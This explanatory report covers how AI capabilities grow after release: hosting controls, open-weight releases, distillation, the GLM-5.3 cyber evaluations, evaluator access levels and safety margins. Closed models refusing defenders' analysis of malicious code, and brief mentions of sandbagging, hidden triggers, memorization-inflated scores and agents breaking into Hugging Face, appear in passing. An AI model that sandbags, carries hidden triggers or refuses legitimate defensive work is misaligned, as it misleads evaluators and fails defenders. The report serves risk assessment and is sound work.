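Techniques invented for one model often work on others. The game log in PRO-LONG, for example, helped both Claude Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Scaffolds built for closed models are also used with open ones. According to the *GLM-5.3* model card, Z.ai ran several tests of this open-weight model in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own closed models.

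### What a host can change

A host can monitor, correct or withdraw its model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, also list limiting the rate of requests, revoking a customer's access and investigating abuse. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer who hosts a model can still publish its weights later, but cannot take them back once they are published.

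Several restrictions in 2026 concerned cybersecurity. In spring, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could write complete exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company offered the model only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI divides access to a single model, GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to extend less restricted access through Daybreak. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies require organisations to register before using the models most capable of writing exploits.

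Under tiers like these, the capability users get from a model depends on which group they are in. On a security task, a registered organisation may get the best result of anyone outside the host, while an ordinary subscriber is refused and scores lower than the model did at launch. If the host admits more organisations, the ceiling rises for those organisations without any new technique.

A host can also act against particular customers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused Claude, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

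The enhancement gap stops changing when a developer retires the model. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5 from its API in December 2026, which gives outsiders about 16 months to improve it. A scaffold invented in 2027 cannot raise GPT-5's score. The best earlier result stays on record, but outsiders can no longer reproduce it. Most users lose little, because a better model is usually available by then. Businesses with a tuned copy and researchers who want to run old and new models in the same scaffold lose more.

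### New training on the same base

GLM-5.3 shows how much more a developer can get from an existing base model in a short time. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released the previous version, GLM-5.2, with open weights on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Both use the same base model, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training. The table gives the scores reported in *GLM-5.3*.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
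|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| CyberGym | Finding software flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | Exploiting flaws, with partial credit | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Exploiting flaws, tasks solved out of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | The same tasks with more time | 39 | 130 |

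The largest gains are in exploiting flaws, and more time did not make up for the older model's training. GLM-5.2 solved 39 ExploitGym tasks in six hours, while GLM-5.3 solved 105 in two. These figures come from the developer, but Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as the previous model at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

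The CyberGym scores need more caution. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a company blog post, points out that finding a crash is only the first step in finding a flaw. In the paper that introduced CyberGym, manual checks of 759 raw crashes confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws.

GLM-5.3's gains do not count towards GLM-5.2's enhancement gap, because the developer did the work and released the result as a new model with its own launch score. They do bear on GLM-5.2's ceiling, because anyone could download that model in June, and a team with Z.ai's methods, data and computing power might have reached something similar by August. It is unclear how small a team could have done this, since Z.ai's model card does not list the cost of the extra training, and outsiders would have started from the finished GLM-5.2, which may be harder to retrain than the base model.

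The speed of the change also matters for testing. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) dated 8 July 2026, puts the model's cyber capabilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6. Five weeks later, Z.ai announced a much stronger model on the same base. CAISI's result could be accurate for the model it tested and still be a poor guide to what further training could produce.

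### Whether anyone keeps improving old weights

A model's realized capability can stop rising even while its ceiling continues to rise. This can happen because a user who wants the best free model can switch to a newer one, which usually takes less work than improving the old one.

Some teams stay with an older base, as Cursor did when it reused Kimi K2.5 for Composer 2.5. A team that already has software, data and experience for one base has a reason to keep using it, and a small old model may also be much cheaper to run than a large new one.

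Download counts are so far weak evidence of whether people go on improving a model after its successor appears. In early September, the GLM-5.3 page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, listed 410,074 downloads in the previous month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. The weights had probably been public for little more than a week. The number of downloads also differs from the number of users, because a company's servers may fetch the same files many times. There may be few fine-tuned versions because retraining a model with 753 billion parameters is expensive, or because other teams needed more time. Only repeated counts over a year or more could show whether the work continues.

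Toh and Jain observe that public sites hold millions of models, a substantial share of which derive from relatively few base releases. Improvement therefore probably concentrates on a few popular models, while many others get little attention.

Open weights can also become hard to use without anyone withdrawing them. OpenRouter is a marketplace where customers pay to use many companies' models. Seven of its ten most-used models in August were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Customers of such a service depend on a host, which can drop an old model when demand falls. They can then look for another host or run the weights themselves.

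Running GLM-5.3 independently is expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* estimates that renting eight suitable processors costs about $30 an hour. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, generating 100 million tokens would take 11.5 days and cost $8,422. That calculation assumes the server generates only one stream of text at a time. Servers can usually handle many requests at once, so someone making hundreds of attempts at a problem would pay much less per token.

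### Distillation from closed models to open ones

The release of a stronger closed model can raise the limit on how capable older open models can become, including those people downloaded long before. Through distillation, someone with API access to the closed model can collect its answers and train open weights on them, if the host does not prevent it.

Distillation also puts abilities beyond the host's control, because the student model keeps them even if the host later revokes the customer's access or retires the teacher. The host's main defence is to make copying harder beforehand, for instance by hiding the model's reasoning or limiting the rate of requests. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training open models on a closed model's harmless outputs narrowed the gap between them by about 40% on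 a test of hazardous chemistry.

Distillation can help developers narrow the gap between open and closed models, but they usually need other methods, such as reinforcement learning, for open models to overtake closed ones. Estimates of this gap do not separate what developers copied from what they worked out themselves.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers often express this distance as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the overall lag at about four months, while CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, was about eight months behind.

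In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The open model GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, which test particular skills, but only like the older Claude Opus 4.5 on longer exercises in simulated networks. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

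Estimates for GLM-5.3 also vary. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, put the model around four months behind leading US systems on cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber tests and finds a longer lag. The table collects the estimates for named models. The two lags for CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 are inferred from release dates.

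| Evaluator | Open model | Field | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Longer cyber exercises | 7 months |
| CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

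The choice of test can change the measured lag by about three months, even for one model in one field, so a single figure such as "four months" is less precise than it sounds. AISI's two ranges are better evidence that the lag has shortened, because the same organisation measured both, although the ranges overlap.

These estimates compare how models performed in evaluators' tests, not how far each could be improved. Holders of open weights may later narrow the gap with further training, while API customers may widen it again with better scaffolds. The lag also depends on whether the comparison includes closed models that most people cannot use. An open model can trail a restricted model by several months and still be the strongest one an ordinary user can get for a particular task.

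### GLM-5.3's staged release

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, so they were not available when it announced the model. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai first gave access to a small group of launch partners and planned to widen it over time. They quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

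Z.ai restricted sensitive exploit functions to vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. At launch, the company opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects. The delay in releasing the weights gave Z.ai and its partners some time to find problems before everyone had the model. Once the weights were public, Z.ai could restrict the exploit functions only on its own service.

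*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's permanent registration schemes. Z.ai made the same one-way move to open weights with GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters. People first used it through OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha, and Z.ai then revealed what it was and published the weights.

### The comparison with Claude Mythos Preview

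In September, Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3. The main result came from ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs web programs. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

Those are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample is also less informative than 410 separate problems would be, because the benchmark has only 41 tasks and each model probably made ten attempts at each. A large difference between the models on this benchmark is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible, and other tests could still show a larger one.

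GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same benchmark in Z.ai's table, but Z.ai gave credit for partial progress and combined what the model achieved in different versions of the test, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits. By Z.ai's measure, Mythos 5, a newer closed model from Anthropic, scored 78.0%. An open model can therefore be close to a company's closed model from the spring but far behind that company's current one.

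Anthropic also ran an internal test in which a model has to take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, Mythos on 6, and GLM-5.2 on none. The difference between the two GLM models is weak evidence of improvement on its own, but it is consistent with the larger gains in Z.ai's tests.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for stronger regulation of AI. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic is considering a stock market listing, and speculates that closed developers may be turning against open models because they are losing customers to them. Anthropic has an interest in presenting open weights as dangerous, but less in telling customers that a cheaper rival nearly matches one of its models, which makes that finding somewhat more credible.

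Other evaluators broadly support the finding that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable for an open model. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI, in its own assessment published on 17 September, judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Tom's Hardware says CAISI placed it on a similar level to Mythos, whereas The Straits Times reports a lag of around four months. Both accounts could be right, because Mythos Preview was about four months old when Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

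The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but the tests were not identical.

Irregular also found that some high scores depended partly on memorized code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which models looked for flaws that researchers had deliberately added to open-source programs. Code that GLM-5.3 had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original code can detect what has changed, which is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorization does not necessarily favor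 GLM-5.3 in comparisons with them, but the scores may overstate how well any of these models would do on private code.

### What holding a model back achieves

If Anthropic's comparison is right, limiting access to Mythos Preview delayed wide access to similar exploit-writing ability by about four months. Fasano and colleagues report that the trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during Project Glasswing. Some of that work might have happened anyway, and the flaws still had to be repaired after they were found, but the delay gave defenders time before attackers could freely download a comparable model.

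Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that restrictions on American developers can do much more. He argues in Hall's article that malicious actors could still get similar capabilities from models that others make freely available. The lag figures support his argument for periods longer than a few months, but they do not show how long the delay would be if open-weight developers also held back their models or could learn less from closed ones.

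Restrictions can also limit what defenders can do with AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models, but they refused to examine some of the malicious code. The company used a Chinese open-weight model instead, which was more useful for that task even though the closed models were stronger.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a broader version of this argument in a public letter in July, writing that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers and that open weights allow more people to find and repair vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied days later that open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop, CBS News reports. The Hugging Face case supports the companies on access for defenders, but a host could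 also provide that access by approving defenders in advance. Hugging Face needed help during an attack, when waiting for approval could have been harmful.

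## Allowing for later improvement in launch evaluations

Before release, a developer has to judge what outsiders will eventually get a model to do. A launch test can inform that judgment only if the testers have at least as much access as users will have. If users will be able to fine-tune the model, a test through an ordinary API leaves out enhancements available to them from the first day. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI Evaluator Forum's recommendation that evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model whenever its users can.

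Testers also need as much money and time as a serious outsider would have. A team with full API access and two days to spend will find less than a customer with a year. Test results can also go out of date when access changes. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever a developer changes a model's training, its tools or the way it is released, so a result for an API would not be enough to justify publishing the weights.

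### Weak elicitation in academic papers

Academic papers often test older models and omit the settings readers need to interpret the results. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to screen 112,303 records published from 2022 to early 2026. They kept 18,574 papers that evaluated a named language model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They then compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

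The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, and the gap grew by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The size of the gap is uncertain. Most papers do not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points.

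Papers tend to omit the settings that matter more for later enhancement. Among papers whose full text the software could read, 71.9% described their prompting strategy. Only 21.2% of those on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on, and 5.6% of those on models that can use tools stated whether the model had access to them. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model.

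Small losses from several settings can combine into a large one. If nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and the losses are independent, the model keeps 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of its performance. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how losses could combine on SWE-bench Verified, with nine successive downgrades that take a score from 80.8% to about 10%. Only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements, and each of those also switches to an older model, so the example does not measure the combined effect on one model.

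The audit may also have missed tools that researchers used but did not report, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with better settings. They studied academic papers rather than developers' launch tests. Developers test their newest models and know the settings, but they can still use a weak scaffold or too small a budget. Readers may mistake one weakly elicited result for a limit on AI in general. An estimated 52.5% of the papers' abstracts included conclusions about AI or language models as a class.

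### What outside evaluators can detect

Developers often ask outside organisations to test a model before release, but the developers decide how much access to give. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access. The last column of the table is partly inferred from how the methods work.

| Evaluator access | What evaluators can do | What they can detect | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
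| Black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning; sometimes test versions without refusals or filters | Abilities that prompting and repeated sampling bring out; obvious weaknesses in safeguards | Abilities and hidden triggers that none of their prompts reach |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune on their own data, change how the model samples its answers, and see token probabilities and some internal values | Hidden abilities that training brings out; more precise estimates of how often the model succeeds | Behavior that appears only after deeper internal changes |
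| White-box | Also see and change all internal values, and train the model towards any objective | Behavior that tests of inputs and outputs miss, including possible sandbagging | The effects of techniques that nobody has invented yet |

These levels of evaluator access do not exactly match users' access. A black-box evaluator may receive a version of the model without refusals, which ordinary customers cannot use, but may be unable to fine-tune it, as some customers can. Only white-box access lets evaluators do close to what people can do with downloaded weights.

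When Charnock and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. This omission matters less for hosted models than for open-weight ones, because users of a hosted model cannot make internal edits either. It still matters somewhat, because a better scaffold next year might bring out an ability that internal edits reveal today.

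Evaluators also have little time. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. In 2025, however, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot build scaffolds for the model or repeat tests that failed. Token probabilities can save some time because they allow a more precise estimate from fewer answers.

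Deeper access can expose trade secrets. For example, researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's internal structure. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with legal agreements and controlled interfaces that let evaluators study a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. They consider grey-box access already practical for the leading companies.

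For open weights, Tse and colleagues recommend retraining and editing the model before release. Like ordinary testing, this gives only a lower bound on the enhancement ceiling, though usually a much more informative one. They overstate what such a test can do when they describe the result as a tighter upper bound on worst-case behavior than ordinary testing provides.

These tests are also expensive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites the computing cost of fine-tuning and the number of models already in circulation, which make it hard to check modified versions after release.

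### The safety margin

Even a very thorough launch test covers only techniques that people know at the time. A safety margin allows for later ones by triggering precautions before the tested score reaches the dangerous level. Let *D* be the danger threshold, *C*(*a*) the best score testers reach with access level *a*, and *m*(*a*) the allowance for later gains. The model clears the test at that access level if

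*C*(*a*) + *m*(*a*) < *D*

This is the same as triggering precautions once the tested score reaches *D* − *m*(*a*).

The allowance has to cover both known techniques that the testers did not try and techniques still to come. A better launch test therefore usually raises *C* and lowers the *m* that a developer needs. If a developer tests with a weak scaffold and adds a small allowance, both *C* and *m* are too low, and the developer underestimates the risk.

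The allowance also depends on how long it must last. Suppose outsiders' best score rises by one point a month, the developer tests every six months, and it needs two months to act on a bad result. A hosted model then needs an allowance of eight points, because the host can restrict or withdraw it within eight months. The developer can't do this after releasing open weights. An allowance of 15 points would last 15 months at the same rate, but people may use the weights for much longer.

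Real gains arrive less evenly. GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score jumped in six days, which would leave little time to respond if the test measured a dangerous capability. Withdrawing a hosted model also does not undo earlier harm or distillation.

Tse and colleagues call early warning signs "yellow lines" and unacceptable outcomes "red lines." They argue that the margin must differ for open weights, but do not give a figure.

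### Developers' commitments and the European code

Since the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve companies have published safety frameworks that describe how they will manage severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, scores these frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion is how a company allows for post-training enhancements when it assesses a model's capabilities. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on it, at 50% each, and seven of the 12 scored 10% or less.

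Microsoft earned its score by committing to retest models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Ten companies scored 10% or less on another criterion, which covers changes outside the company, such as the falling cost of elicitation. Across all 65 criteria, total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

The table sets out what Stelling and colleagues found in four of the frameworks.

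| Company | Provisions on later improvement | Provisions on access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Counts widely accessible enhancements; schedules new tests by time elapsed and by changes in compute | Judges some safeguards against people with realistic access and resources |
| OpenAI | Describes several elicitation methods in detail | Lists access for vetted users only as one type of safeguard |
| Google DeepMind | Considers evidence beyond the model itself; may revise its safety arguments after release | Recommends stronger protection against theft of the weights for more capable models |
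| Meta | Notes that cost may become less of a barrier to misuse; uses observations of deployed models to judge safeguards | Limits access to models at its critical risk level to a small number of experts |

None of these provisions includes a measured allowance for later gains, such as a stated number of points. Google DeepMind's concern with theft is relevant to access levels because someone who steals a hosted model's weights can do everything that a holder of open weights can.

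Companies revise these documents, so the table, which covers the versions that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, may not match the current rules. Anthropic, for instance, published a third version of its policy in February 2026, and the provisions above come from earlier wording. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice. Several of the reviewers had helped write the risk-management proposal that their criteria came from, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with that proposal.

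The commitments have some legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as one. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make violations harder to establish.

In the EU, developers can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues describe several of its provisions that bear on later improvement. Developers should reduce the risk that evaluators under-elicit a model's capabilities. For monitoring after release, developers must give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' reasoning. The code requires "appropriate" access without specifying the methods. Charnock and colleagues link their access levels to the code's standards, but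 acknowledge that others may interpret the code differently.

The EU's rules also divide responsibility for changes after release. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider if the change significantly alters its capabilities, generality or systemic risk. A company that retrains open weights can therefore take on some duties of its own, but the rule is less useful against someone who publishes a modified version anonymously.

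### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer scores a hazardous ability from 0 to 100 and sets the danger threshold at 60. It tests one model with the methods available at each access level, then allows for later gains by adding 8 points to the score for hosted access and 15 to the score for open weights, which it cannot recall.

| Access level | Best tested score | Allowance | Total | Result | Allowance at which the model would fail |
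|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 34 | 8 | 42 | Clears | 26 |
| API | 48 | 8 | 56 | Clears | 12 |
| Fine-tuning API | 55 | 8 | 63 | Fails | 5 |
| Open weights | 66 | 15 | 81 | Fails | Fails with no allowance |

The developer could offer the model by chat and API but would need further precautions before offering fine-tuning. It might restrict fine-tuning to approved customers or exclude certain kinds of training data, and then test again. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar approach to open weights, with tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of use instead of a choice between open and closed.

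The results for the API and the fine-tuning API depend on the allowance. If the developer lowers the hosted allowance from 8 to 4, the fine-tuning total falls to 59 and the model clears at that access level. If it raises the allowance to 13, the API total reaches 61 and only chat access clears. The result for open weights does not depend on the allowance, because the testers passed the threshold without it.

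Nobody knows what the right allowance is. Measured gains range from about one point, for larger budgets on some software benchmarks, to 18 points for PRO-LONG's game log. In the example, all three hosted levels would pass with an allowance of one point, but only chat would pass with 18. A developer can't simply use one of these gains as its allowance, because they come from different tests with different scales and a good launch test would already include some of them. Eli and Joel looked for a general trend but did not find a usable figure either.

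A developer can still report the range of allowances for which its decision holds. Here, the decision to offer chat access is fairly secure, because later gains would have to reach 26 points to overturn it. The decision to offer an API is much less secure. Underestimating a score in testing reduces the margin just as later gains do, and a four-point underestimate of the API score would eliminate its remaining margin.

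### A lower threshold for open weights

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a risk threshold at a lower score than a hosted one. A developer can evaluate a hosted model largely as users will receive it, with its instructions, filters and monitoring in place. People who download an open-weight model can remove all of these and retrain it, so its score at release is a poorer guide to what it will do.

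The worked example shows how large this effect could be. Testers scored 14 points higher with an API than in the chat test, 21 points higher with fine-tuning and 32 points higher with the weights. Suppose these differences are the same for similar models, and the developer has run only the chat test. To keep the total below the dangerous level of 60, the chat score would have to be below 52 for a chat release, 38 for an API, 31 for a fine-tuning API and 13 for open weights.

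This adjustment can count the same risk twice. If the developer measured the score of 66 after retraining the model, it should not also lower the threshold just because people can retrain open weights. It may still have other reasons to lower the threshold. Tse and colleagues point out that more people can use the weights, in more settings, without monitoring. Those conditions make misuse more likely even if the model's ability stays the same.

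The threshold also depends on how well society can withstand misuse. Tse and colleagues note that open weights can help defenders build their own tools and respond faster, so the same score might be acceptable later if defences improve faster than threats. That would justify raising the threshold only once the defences are in place, because a developer cannot take the weights back if the defences fail to appear.

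### Comparison with models already available

The main objection to a fixed threshold is that a release matters only if it adds to what people can already do. The first *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that the risks of openness should be judged by "marginal risk", the increase or decrease in risk relative to existing alternatives such as closed models and other technologies.

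In the worked example, suppose people can already download another model with a total of 78. Publishing the new model would raise the best available total by three points, to 81. Both totals are above the danger threshold, so withholding the new model would not remove the danger. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds little risk if it only reproduces what is already cheap and easy to get. They recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for open models well below that level.

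The comparison is fair only if both models have had similar enhancement. OpenAI's gpt-oss study compared a new model after retraining with older ones that had no such training, which can exaggerate the difference. The difference can be hidden if only the older models have been enhanced. Tse and colleagues say most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

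The kind of access to the existing model also matters. If the model with a total of 78 is available only through an API, its host can still restrict access. Publishing the weights of a model with a total of 81 would then add only three points of capability, but it would also make access permanent, a change that can't be seen by comparing scores alone.

Some companies consider marginal risk in their safety rules. In the versions Stelling and colleagues reviewed, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI had a similar clause. Meta's commitment to stop development applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a threat.

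Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry if each company measures itself against the others. Suppose the best available model has a total of 51, and developers may release anything that adds no more than three points. Four successive releases could take the total to 63, past the danger threshold of 60, without any breaking the rule. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. A developer could also compare each new model with a baseline from a fixed date, so that each release does not raise the baseline for the next.
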